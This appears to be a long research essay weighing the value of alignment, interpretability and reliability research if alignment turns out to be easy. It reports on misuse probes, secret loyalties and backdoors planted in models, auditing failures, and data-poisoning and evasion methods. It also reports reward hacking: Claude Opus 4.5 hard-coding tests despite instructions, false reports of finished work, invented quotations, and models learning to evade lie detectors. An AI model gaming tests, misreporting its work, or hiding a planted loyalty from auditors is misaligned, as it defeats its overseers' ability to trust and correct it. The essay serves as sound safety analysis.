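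The advances in the two 2026 papers are mostly good machine-learning engineering. In the Gemini work, the gains came from better ways of combining scores across tokens. An automated system that uses a language model to rewrite and test programs tried about 2,500 probe designs and closed roughly half of the gap between the attention probe it started from and the best possible performance. In the Claude work, the two-stage design and faster models and software together cut compute by a factor of 5.4, and adding the probe cut it by a further factor of about eight, for a fortyfold reduction overall. The largest clear improvement in robustness came earlier, from letting one classifier read the question and answer together, which did not involve interpretability.

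Ambitious interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's computations, for example with sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states down into components that people may be able to name. Both papers mention misuse classifiers built on such components, but neither team used them in its final system. On this evidence, preventing misuse is a reason to fund work on probes and monitoring, but only a weak reason to fund ambitious interpretability.

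Cunningham and colleagues found that, besides using less compute, the probe that read hidden states tended to make different mistakes from a separate language model, more so than two separate language models did from each other. Combining the probe with a small classifier therefore stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, although the second pair took more compute to run. A team that looked only at text would have missed this modest scientific result, which has an immediate use.

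Work on misaligned models may also help prevent misuse. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) wanted to catch secretly misaligned models, and expected to have very few confirmed cases to learn from. One of their two test tasks was spotting spam. With one to ten examples of spam, adding a large number of harmless emails to the training data usually produced a better probe than using equal numbers of each. A company that has just discovered a new kind of misuse is in a similar position, with a few bad cases and millions of innocent ones. But Tyagi and Heimersheim say that spam is an easy concept for a modern model, and they do not claim that the method works for subtler ones.

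The teams that did the production work were at the companies whose models they protect, and both companies had commercial reasons to do it. A company bears the expense of computing and of annoying its customers, but a missed attack mostly harms people outside the company. This may help explain why the clearest progress so far has been in making defenses cheaper to run, and the least in stopping attackers who adapt. If donors or governments want to fund work that companies wouldn't have done anyway, robustness against adaptive attackers looks like the better choice, provided that the problem can be solved at all.

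## Aligned systems and the people who control them

Safeguards against outside users do not restrain the people who run the system, or a government that can give them orders. In a world where alignment is easy, these people have AI that reliably does what they want, partly because of alignment research. If they are the main danger left, some of that research may have done harm, and more of it may add to the danger.

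Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss this worry in detail. They focus on future AI that is better than people at virtually every kind of intellectual work and pursues goals on its own, although they think a milder version of the problem may already exist.

### How alignment could make misuse easier

Someone who wants to use AI to set up a dictatorship needs it to carry out a long plan, which might involve manipulating the public for months before anyone notices. A system with other aims would sooner or later depart from the plan. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore think that catastrophic misuse of a system with no alignment at all would be extremely hard, and in many cases perhaps impossible. Alignment techniques remove this obstacle because they make a system's behaviour predictable and let people adjust it precisely. Many of these techniques, if they work as intended, therefore plausibly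 make a misuse catastrophe more likely.

The meaning of "aligned" doesn't by itself imply that operators could use an aligned system to harm others. Friederich argued in 2023 that it does, because a completely aligned system by definition does whatever its operators want, so they could use it to dominate everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that it depends on whose goals the system serves. If it serves everyone whose interests matter morally, there is no one outside that group for it to harm. They find no contradiction in such a system, so they ask what happens with the techniques developers actually use.

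Alignment techniques can serve bad goals as well as good ones. RLHF pushes a model towards whatever the people rating its outputs prefer. Representation engineering finds the pattern of internal activity that goes with a trait such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens it while the model runs to make the model more or less honest. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" (2022) acknowledges that its method lowers the barrier to training models that "behave in ways their creators intend", and so makes it "easier to train pernicious systems" (quoted in Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung).

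The premise that misuse requires control over the system is most plausible for long plans. A partially aligned system might be too unreliable to run a dictatorship but still help one person commit a terrible act. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that partial alignment could give people enough control to misuse a system but too little to prevent it from taking over.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish two ways a system can be aligned with a person. It is statically aligned if its goals match the person's current goals, and dynamically aligned if its goals keep matching as the person's goals change. Suppose a minister wants an AI system to run the tax office fairly, and a year later wants it to find pretexts for prosecuting his opponents. A statically aligned system would keep running the office fairly, whereas a dynamically aligned one would start looking for pretexts. Dynamic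 alignment therefore carries the greater risk of misuse, but static alignment carries the greater risk of misalignment, because people also change their goals for good reasons and the system would not follow them. Training a model to follow arbitrary instructions seems to produce dynamic alignment, while training it towards a fixed set of preferences seems to produce static alignment. They leave open which description fits current methods better, but intent alignment, which covers *whatever* developers or users want, is closer to the dynamic kind. If alignment turned out to be easy in this sense, we would then get the kind with the greater risk of misuse.

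How alignment raises the risk depends on who is misusing the system. Users can type requests and sometimes fine-tune a model through the company's service. Training for helpfulness and honesty makes the model's answers more useful, including the harmful ones, while training for harmlessness makes harmful answers harder to get. If the refusals fail, users get more effective help with causing harm than they would from a model without this training.

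Designers don't have to get around a model's refusals, because they can retrain it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this the most straightforward scenario. The designers need not be malicious themselves, since a government or an employer could coerce them. Anyone who steals the model's parameters could retrain it in much the same way.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung exempt robustness research, which tries to keep a system's behaviour stable when inputs are unusual or hostile. They see no direct path from it to a misuse catastrophe, because it does not determine what the behaviour is and it makes refusals harder to bypass. They add that nobody could redirect a perfectly robust system whose goals were bad from the start. They count this as a misalignment risk, but it applies equally when a designer has chosen the bad goal on purpose. If the head of a company trains a model to favour him,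 robustness will make that preference harder for anyone to remove later. The exemption therefore seems right for misuse by users but doubtful for misuse by designers.

### What more research adds if control already exists

If alignment is easy, someone who wants to seize power with AI can already make a system obey, so better methods hardly help them. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone will try this in circumstances where an obedient system would let them succeed. If alignment is hard, research might raise the chance that the system obeys from 30% to 80%, adding 2.5 percentage points to the risk of a successful takeover. If alignment is easy, research might raise that chance from 95% to 97%, adding 0.1 points. Even if the next project barely changes the risk, past alignment work as a whole may have created a serious danger.

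But this reply also weakens the case for the research. If current methods are so good that improving them gives a dictator nothing, improving them gives honest users very little as well. Nobody can claim both that a project will make aligned systems much better at doing what people want and that it won't help dictators.

The reply also leaves out who can use the existing techniques and how many people they have to involve. The human raters in RLHF can notice if they are rewarding something sinister. Constitutional AI relies on them much less, so fewer people need to know what the training is for. Research that reduces the work alignment takes without improving the result could therefore still help a small group act in secret. The effect is probably modest at leading companies, which already have both methods, and nobody has measured it. The reply fails altogether if alignment is easy only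 up to some level of capability, because research that extends control beyond that level gives people a power that nobody had before, which they can also use for good.

Developers could instead train a model to refuse abuse by its own makers, and to some extent they already do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that GPT-4 resists harmful requests even from its designers. They expect that a superhuman system with a firm goal of resisting misuse would mostly succeed, but they doubt that developers will reliably build one. Customers don't want an assistant that resists instructions. Many safety researchers also want systems to be corrigible, which means that people can correct them, but people who can correct a system can also repurpose it. A model that resisted retraining to protect the public from its maker would also look much like one protecting an aim it had picked up by accident.

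Even so, refusal makes abuse harder. An executive who cannot tell the model to help him has to change it, which takes time, access to the training systems, and probably some collaborators. It may also leave records. Secret tampering remains a danger after refusal training, but other people at least have a chance to discover it.

Some safety work need not increase the risk of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung propose a programme of "worst-case AI safety", which would look for ways to prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone fine control over what a system does. They consider AI control promising, which means monitoring and restricting a system so that it can do little harm even if it is untrustworthy. They also favour social measures, such as slowing the race between developers and clarifying who is liable for harm, which would usually reduce the risks of both takeover and misuse.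 If alignment is easy, less of this programme is needed, but monitoring and restricting a system is still useful when someone may have tampered with it.

Representation engineering is among the research that people defend as useful whether alignment is easy or hard, and it is the part of interpretability most open to this objection. Activation probes could give a model's owner more control over its users, even though they only read the model's internal states and give nobody more control over the model. With the right labelled examples, the method that flags requests about nerve agents would also flag conversations about organising a strike, and it takes so little compute that screening everyone would be practical.

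Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say alignment techniques may be worth using even if they inevitably increase misuse, depending on how much the risks of AI takeover and misuse each change. If alignment is hard, a large fall in takeover risk could easily justify some extra misuse. If alignment is easy, there is little takeover risk left to reduce, so a project that gives people finer control over AI needs other benefits to justify it.

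### Takeover by people and takeover by AI

How much the danger from people in control matters also depends on how a human takeover compares with an AI takeover. If alignment is easy, the human takeover could be worse, even though a tyrant shares most human needs. People who seize absolute power are not typical of humanity, and they might inflict suffering on purpose. Some people would consider extinction preferable to the worst such regimes. Developers, meanwhile, try to train decent values into their systems, and if that training works well, an AI system that somehow took over might still treat people tolerably. If alignment is hard, an AI takeover could easily be worse, because the system's values might have nothing to do with what anyone intended.

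Comparing how bad human and AI takeovers would be is a poor guide to what to do if alignment is easy. Accidental AI takeover is unlikely in that case, so a human takeover would mostly replace a future with no takeover. If alignment is hard, a human coup would offer little protection against AI takeover. The plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to check it, so a misaligned system would have an excellent opportunity to take power itself. Preventing coups therefore looks worthwhile in both cases, whichever kind of takeover is worse.

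### Hidden loyalties

Alignment research may help here by detecting secret loyalties. A model has a secret loyalty if it covertly advances the interests of a particular person or group while appearing to work normally. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) takes the idea from *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought that identifies secret loyalties to the leaders of institutions as a key risk factor for coups. Seizing a country has usually required the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plot. If AI systems do their work, a plotter needs fewer people. A system openly loyal to him would alert everyone else, so he has good reason to hide the loyalty.

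Even if alignment is easy, someone could deliberately train a deceptive model that is secretly loyal to them. This might be simpler than if alignment were hard, since training would more reliably produce what the designer intended. The model would be perfectly intent-aligned with the person who planted the loyalty. Research on finding concealed aims could then help detect that loyalty, even if the research wasn't intended for this purpose.

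In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) rank secret loyalties as the most severe kind of tampering. The mildest is a general political bias, which evaluators can find by asking enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because the harmful behaviour appears only after a trigger, such as a particular phrase, so every test may miss it. A sophisticated secret loyalty needs no trigger, because the model works out how to serve its hidden master in each situation and how to avoid discovery.

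Backdoors are already feasible. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher working alone got around the safeguards of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, in 2025 by leaving text in public places from which its developer collected training data. The most serious version of the threat is a model with sophisticated secret loyalties. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the awareness, intelligence and agency for this, but may acquire them in the near future. How soon depends on how fast models become more capable, and easy alignment would not slow that progress.

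### What auditors have found

Researchers test auditing methods by planting an aim in a model and seeing whether someone else can find it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran a blind experiment in which some teams trained models with hidden objectives and others, with varying kinds of access, tried to discover them. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary, methods based on sparse autoencoders could recover hidden objectives, while asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. These results are more encouraging for ambitious interpretability than the work on misuse was.

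Later work makes the advantage of examining a model's internals less certain. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties. None of the models discloses its behaviour when asked. Of the tools given to an automated investigator, the most effective had other models write a wide variety of prompts for the target model, which requires no understanding of its internals. Success also depended heavily on how the behaviour was trained in. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations, and better training against detection made audits harder still. A method that detects a planted aim may therefore fail if someone plants the same aim more skilfully.

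Lamerton and Roger studied secret loyalties by training three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model, to favour one politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit this politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. In test conversations with such users, each model showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. This fell to at most 2.5% when the user did not hold such views, and at most 1% when the views favoured a different politician.

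The experimenters then varied what an auditor knew. With five kinds of fixed prompts, an auditor who knew only that models can have secret loyalties found nothing in any of the three models. Knowing which situation triggered the behaviour, but not whom it served, didn't help either. An auditor who knew the politician but not the trigger exposed the loyalty in 0% to 17% of attempts, depending on the model and the technique.

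Even a positive result was hard to interpret. When the experimenters gave the politician's name and the trigger to Petri, an automated tool that holds whole conversations with a model, it drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three models. But the smallest model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before its loyalty training. An auditor therefore needs to compare results across politicians. With the fixed prompts, the middle-sized model showed the behaviour 18% of the time for the right politician and 4% to 8% of the time for four others, which suggests loyalty to that politician in particular.

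In principle, an auditor could test every possible beneficiary with every possible trigger. With 50 beneficiaries, 40 triggers and 20 conversations for each pair, this takes 40,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search too expensive even for a moderately broad list. A rich company or a government could perhaps afford 40,000 conversations. For a coup, the list of plausible beneficiaries is also short, starting with the heads of the company and the government. The triggers are the bigger problem, because the search will fail if the real trigger is not on the list.

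The experiment may overstate or understate how hard loyalties are to find. The models were small, and their narrow loyalty often failed to appear outside the kind of conversation used in training, which helped it escape notice. A model meant to help with a coup would have to act on its loyalty in many more situations, each of which would give auditors another chance to find it. But a model capable of that might also recognise an audit and behave well until it was over.

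Checking the training data worked better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger had another model rate how worrying 100 random conversations from each mixture of training data were. When planted examples made up 12.5% of the mixture, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were planted. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at about 3% it was one of three. These counts are tiny, and they don't include planted examples that got lower ratings. A random hundred from the 12.5% mixture should contain about twelve planted examples, so probably more than half did not get the highest rating. An auditor doesn't need to catch most of them, though, because one clear example is reason enough to investigate.

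A more careful attacker could defeat this check too. Banerjee and Aarne describe a method of planting behaviour that got past a checking model even when the experimenters told the checking model exactly how the attack worked and what to look for. If inspecting the data fails, auditors must examine the trained model itself, which is the best argument for interpretability in this setting. Lamerton and Roger did not try methods that look inside the model, but they cite earlier work in which simple probes detected backdoors. Nobody yet knows whether those probes would work on a model trained to defeat them.

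### Who would run the audit

The more promising checks need the training data or the model's internal states, and the company's leaders control access to both. Banerjee and Aarne think senior executives deserve particular scrutiny for this reason. Executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as examples of what happens when powerful people aren't held accountable.

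A company's own auditors are much better placed to catch a foreign spy or a rogue engineer planting a loyalty in a model than to catch the chief executive doing it. The leadership wants to know about spies and rogue engineers, and will give the auditors what they need to find them. The company might do some of this work without outside funding to protect its reputation, although Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market incentives will produce enough. A chief executive, however, can decide what the auditors see. He can also test the planted loyalty against the company's own auditing tools and retrain the model until it passes.

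Outside auditors are harder to obstruct if laws or agreements guarantee them access. They would still need to know they were examining the right model, because a dishonest company could show them a clean copy and deploy another. Banerjee and Aarne propose comparing digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a model's parameters. If the deployed model has the same fingerprint as the one the auditors examined, they are the same model. Banerjee and Aarne also propose requiring several people to approve each release and keeping a log that nobody can alter.

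The training data is harder to authenticate. An executive could leave the planted examples out of what he shows auditors. To catch him, they would need a complete record of the training run, or a way to repeat it exactly and check that it produces the same model. Banerjee and Aarne say that keeping such records would probably take impractical amounts of storage, and that both approaches need more research. This work is mostly security engineering, and a donor worried about coups might achieve more by funding it than by funding another method for interpreting models, because even a perfect method won't help auditors who don't have the real model and data.

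A government could insist on access, and Banerjee and Aarne propose a leading role for the US government because companies alone cannot match foreign intelligence services. That makes sense if the danger is a foreign power or a company's own leaders, but it is much less reassuring if the AI's loyalty is to the government itself. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest that agencies buy AI from several developers and use each system to check the others' work. A plotter would then have to corrupt every system or risk being exposed by one he had missed. A government with power over every developer might manage that, but it would have to involve people at each company, any of whom could reveal the plan.

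## Reliability, and whether companies would pay for it anyway

Many AI failures, unlike misuse and secret loyalties, don't involve anyone who means harm. A model can give a lawyer a precedent that doesn't exist, or give a programmer code that passes the tests without fixing the bug. Such faults could persist even if alignment is easy, and some interpretability, oversight and evaluation research reduces them. But companies that sell AI already have a reason to do that research, because customers pay for reliable products.

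### Mistakes and bad aims

A system with good aims can, by mistake, produce the same output as one with bad aims. For example, when a user asks for quotations from a document, a model may supply plausible sentences that aren't in it. Coding models sometimes hard-code the answer a test expects. Suppose a test for a postage calculator checks that a 3-kilogram parcel costs £8. Instead of fixing the calculation, the model adds a line that returns 8 whenever the weight is 3. The test passes, but the program still gives the wrong price for other parcels. A model may also leave part of a task undone and then report that everything works.

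People who disagree about whether alignment is easy also disagree about what these faults are. In a case they argued over in late 2025, a user gave ChatGPT a scanned PDF and asked for quotations. It invented some, and when the user insisted on real ones, it invented more. The user thought this was close to lying, because the model had probably registered that it couldn't read the file, and the quotations were just the kind that would have scored highly in training if they had been real. Others thought this explanation unnecessary, because a model filling in a missing quotation will produce something that looks like one whether or not it is trying to fool anyone. When another researcher tried the same file, the free version of ChatGPT said it couldn't read it. The paid version supplied short, genuine quotations from elsewhere without mentioning that it couldn't read the file.

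A model's behavior can also fall between lying and failing. It can bullshit, in the philosopher's sense of speaking without regard to whether what it says is true. Training that rewards a model for sounding right can produce bullshit without any plan to mislead. As models improve, mistakes that come from incompetence should become rarer and deliberate deception would become harder to catch, but bullshit should last as long as training rewards it.

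Whether these faults belong to an easy world also depends on what the model is trying to do. A model that tries to quote accurately and fails is still intent-aligned, so research that makes it fail less often is valuable in an easy world. But a model isn't intent-aligned if it registers that it has no quotation and tries to make the user believe otherwise. If very capable systems kept doing this despite ordinary training, alignment would be hard, and research that fixed the problem would be valuable for that reason. An easy world can still include near-miss goals, such as passing tests instead of writing working code, as long as developers can find and patch them.

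Experiments can partly settle the matter. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. Even when the prompt asked it to report the problem and not to hard-code the tests, it cheated 35% of the time. It's hard to explain this as a misunderstanding of what the user wanted. False reports of finished work are also suspicious, because the model's record of what it just did contains evidence of the failure. Invented facts are the easiest of these faults to explain as error, and researchers understand their causes best.

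### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces invented facts to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. It can learn grammar from patterns in the text, but no pattern predicts an obscure person's birthday, which the text may mention once or never. The model still learns that a date follows words like "was born on".

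The paper turns this into a theorem by treating the model as a judge of other people's statements. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half random errors, and say that the model judges a statement true if it gives that statement more than a certain probability. Then

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Here |*V*| is the number of acceptable replies to a question, |*E*| is the number of wrong ones, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, which should be small after this stage. A question about a birthday has two acceptable replies (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term is about half a percent. If the model misjudges 10% of the pile, it must get at least about 19% of its own statements wrong, less *δ*. For facts without any pattern, the share that a model invents will be roughly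 at least the share that appears only once in its training text, even if that text contains no errors.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". If *p* is the probability that the model's best guess is right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns nothing. Guessing therefore scores better however small *p* is, and a developer who picks the highest-scoring version of a model will tend to pick one that guesses when it is unsure.

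The remedy is to subtract points for errors. With a penalty of *L* for a wrong answer, a guess earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence *t*, set *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*) and solve for the penalty:

*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 (the 2025 preprint misprints it as 2). A model that is 80% sure then gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average by answering, one that is 60% sure loses 0.6, and one that is 75% sure breaks even. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50% and 9 for a threshold of 90%.

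Some school exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, and that established benchmarks should adopt this practice, because few people look at separate tests for hallucination. Without a stated penalty, nobody can say how cautious the ideal model would be, since a wrong guess about an acronym does little damage while one about a lift's capacity could kill someone.

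*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four leading models of the time on 4,326 short factual questions, with and without a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table shows the share of right and wrong answers when the question mentions no scoring rule, then the average score when the question states that an error loses one point. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from two published scores, one of which subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

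| Model | Right, without → with safeguard | Wrong, without → with safeguard | Score with stated penalty of 1, without → with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered GPT-5's share of right answers by 7 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 30. Most users would welcome that trade, but it lowers the model's score on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. When the question states the penalty for wrong answers, the safeguard improves every model's score. Kalai and colleagues also report an improvement when the stated penalty is zero, although the safeguard then works slightly differently, picking the better of two answers and never abstaining.

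The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that answered every question with "I don't know" would have beaten them.

Better scoring therefore only helps if training can make models respond to it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes how an earlier attempt to train models on confidence targets stated in the prompt failed to make them behave differently at different targets, and proposes a training method meant to fix this. *I-CALM* (2026) takes a cheaper approach, leaving the model unchanged and stating the payoffs in the prompt, along with norms that favour truthfulness and humility. Neither approach requires understanding what happens inside the model.

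### Probes for invented facts

A probe could help when generating a second answer for comparison is too expensive, or when the text is too long to compare. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that score every token as a model writes and flag invented names, dates and citations. These probes work like the ones that detect misuse, but they check the model's own answer for falsehoods.

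The hard part was getting labels. The team had models write long, detailed answers on medicine, law, history and other subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date or citation and marked it as supported or not. Its labels were far from perfect. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When the team planted errors in Wikipedia passages, Claude caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

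The main measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen invented item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing would score 0.5. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, a plain linear probe reached 0.87, and a version that also trains small adjustments to the model itself reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which has the model answer several times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning, reached 0.71. The better probe did as well on medical questions from a separate dataset, and it reached 0.875 at spotting wrong answers to mathematics problems, although it hadn't been trained on any.

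These are good research results but would make a frustrating product. If a user tolerates false alarms on 10% of the real items, the better probe catches 72% of the invented ones. In an answer with 40 names and dates, four of them invented, the probe would flag about three of the invented ones and about four of the real ones, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong. Obeso and colleagues also had the system stop and say "I don't know" whenever a score went above a threshold. When this reduced errors meaningfully, it also lost about half of the correct answers, and they judge the method not yet reliable enough for production. The probe also isn't designed to catch false statements about real things, such as the claim that one real judge wrote another's opinion.

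The probes find signs of falsehood inside a model as it writes, but these signs don't necessarily show that the model is lying. A probe trained on one model's hidden states did almost as well when that model read text written by another, losing only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUC. The probes therefore seem to detect general signs that a claim is doubtful, which need not be a record that the model made the claim up. A model's hidden states can contain information that a claim is doubtful without the model using it, just as a careless writer can miss an error they would have caught on rereading.

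### Training with a lie detector

A company could also use such a detector earlier, during training, to avoid rewarding falsehood. But the model may learn to fool the detector. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) measured when this happens.

The experiment uses about 65,000 scenarios in which a model knows something awkward and can reply truthfully or deceptively. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance director asks whether anything unusual has happened lately. The experiment assumes that cheap raters prefer the deceptive reply because they can't tell that it is false. Costlier raters, who can tell, label 5% of the data. A probe trained on those labels then checks the rest, and anything it flags goes to a costlier rater. This is a form of oversight, since a small amount of careful checking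 has to cover a large amount of data. In effect, a lie that the probe misses earns 2 points, the truth earns 1, and a lie that the probe catches loses 1.

If the probe catches a share *d* of lies, a lie chosen at random earns 2(1 − *d*) − *d* = 2 − 3*d* on average, which beats the truth only if *d* is below a third. Yet a model still lied 93% of the time after training with a probe that catches 57% of lies. The training method has the model try out replies and reinforces the ones that score best, so the model can learn which kinds of lie the probe misses. With a probe that caught 95%, the trained model lied only 8% of the time.

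Two changes made it safer to train with weaker probes. A strong enough penalty for drifting away from the original, fairly honest model pushed lying towards zero, even with a probe that caught only about 70% of lies. Training on fixed pairs of replies instead of the model's own attempts also helped, because it gave the model little chance to experiment. With a probe that caught 82% of lies, that method produced a model that lied 15% of the time. Cundy and Gleave recommend using probes that catch more than 90% of lies, and keeping a separate probe out of training to check whether the model has learned to evade the first.

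It is doubtful that this counts as an easy-world payoff. If training makes models deceive their raters unless someone adds a lie detector, ordinary training isn't enough, and the situation is at least level 4 on Martin's scale, where scalable oversight becomes necessary. The method would still be useful in an easy world as a cheaper way to get honest reports, but much of its value is in harder ones. The experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters, and Cundy and Gleave say it is unclear whether the approach would work on much larger ones.

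Hard-coded tests may take less ingenuity to catch. The special case is visible in the code, so a second model that reviews every change could in principle spot it without access to hidden states. The reviewer would have more trouble catching a false report about work that left no such trace.

### Sparse autoencoders and the pragmatic turn

All the successful detectors so far are linear probes or close relatives of them. For several years, many researchers put more hope in ambitious interpretability, and their main tool was the sparse autoencoder. It learns a long list of directions, **d**₁, **d**₂ and so on, and approximates each hidden state **x** as a weighted sum of them:

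**x** ≈ *a*₁**d**₁ + *a*₂**d**₂ + … + *a*ₘ**d**ₘ

Training rewards accurate approximations of hidden states and penalises using many non-zero weights, so each approximation uses only a few of the thousands of directions. Researchers hope each direction will stand for one recognisable idea, such as a city or a tone of flattery. They don't have to choose these ideas in advance, as they would when training a probe.

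Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda, the team's leader, recalls that in the first half of the year they improved their measures of how well the autoencoders approximated hidden states but learned little about whether the technique was useful. They then tried it on practical tasks. The autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. But when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, the autoencoders did worse than linear probes and steering vectors, which are directions added to a hidden state to change a model's behaviour in a chosen way.

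Other work fits this pattern. Cundy and Gleave tried a lie detector built on sparse autoencoders and found it generally did worse than the plain probe. Sparse autoencoders did help in the auditing experiments, where the hidden objective was unknown. Companies already know they want to detect invented facts, false reports and cheating on tests, so sparse autoencoders have little to offer there. They may be more useful for finding faults nobody has identified yet.

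Nanda's team now practises what it calls pragmatic interpretability, in which a project starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI. The researchers choose a task on today's models to measure their progress, then try the simplest methods first. They still explore out of curiosity, but aim to check after two weeks whether this exploration has produced anything that works.

Some critics think this combines the disadvantages of two approaches, because researchers still have to do the extra work of studying a model's internals but now also have to beat methods that ignore them. These critics expect the projects that survive to be the ones that improve a score, whether or not anyone has understood anything. Others object that the most important discoveries rarely come from people who ask in advance what they will be good for, and that a field that stops trying for deep understanding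 will not get it by accident. Supporters of the turn accept that some researchers should pursue basic science, but argue that too many already do and that most progress comes in small steps.

If alignment is easy, the second objection is weaker, because the main reason to want a deep understanding of these systems was to catch dangers that ordinary methods would miss. The first objection is harder to dismiss. Someone who only wants fewer invented facts should use whatever reduces them, and in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, a method that asks the model twice cut GPT-5's wrong answers by two thirds. Probes may still be needed, since semantic entropy, which also compares several answers, did much worse than probes on long texts. But interpretability has to compete with methods any software company could try.

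As research becomes more pragmatic and gets closer to fixing known problems in current products, it becomes more useful in a world where alignment is easy. But companies also become more likely to do it without being asked, which reduces its counterfactual value.

### Would companies have done it anyway?

The clearest historical case is RLHF. According to *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress*, a personal blog post, researchers proposed the method in 2017 and five years later it proved crucial to making language models useful. Alignment research thus helped to create the modern AI industry, which is about as large a payoff as one could ask for if alignment is easy. (If alignment is hard, bringing powerful AI closer may have been a serious cost.)

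However valuable RLHF has been, the value of its inventors' decision to work on it depends on how long others would have taken to find it or something as good. The blog post doesn't estimate this, but the date suggests that people who cared about alignment for other reasons had a chance to find it years before there was commercial demand. In 2017 nobody was selling anything like today's chatbots, so customers can't have been demanding that they follow instructions. Every leading developer now needs this training for its main product, so a researcher who improves it today should expect to be ahead by months at best.

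The blog post also describes how market pressure might affect companies that build AI systems to do research in future. If those systems try to deceive the people who evaluate their work, the post predicts that the first of them will be caught and written off as useless. Companies would then have to solve that much of the alignment problem to have a product at all. This is a good argument about deception that evaluators catch, but a system whose deception went unnoticed would appear to work well.

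Some reliability research may also be redundant because the faults it addresses disappear as models become more capable. In the tests by Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons through a problem step by step, counted letters reliably. This improvement didn't require a safety programme on letter-counting. If a "safety" score mostly measures this kind of fault, it will rise with every new generation of models, and critics call it safetywashing when a team presents that rise as its own achievement.

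The tendency to guess rather than abstain seems to be different. On the same 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got slightly more right than its GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it abstained more often. A benchmark that counted only right answers would rank o4-mini higher, which is the wrong order for most purposes. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, also rejects the idea that only larger models can avoid hallucinations, since a model can always abstain.

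More recent figures suggest the same, though they come from a weak source. The website Live in the Future reports hallucination rates from spring 2026 of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These rates presumably show how often a model gave a wrong answer when it didn't have the right one, since GPT-5.5 also got 57% of all questions right. GPT-5.5 had the highest score of the three on a general index of ability. If the figures are even roughly correct, general progress alone doesn't stop models from bluffing, and developers differ a good deal in how much they have done to reduce it.

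The funding of the research discussed here gives slight but direct evidence about who pays for what. Three of the four people who worked out the scoring argument in 2025 were at OpenAI, so a company supplied a critique of the tests it competes on. Most of the money for the two studies of detectors came from outside the companies. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, supported the work on invented facts, although one of its lead authors was on a fellowship from Anthropic. AISI and the charity Schmidt Sciences paid for the work on lie detectors. Companies might have done similar studies later, or already done them without publishing. Google and Anthropic have shown with their probes against misuse that they can build such detectors when they want to.

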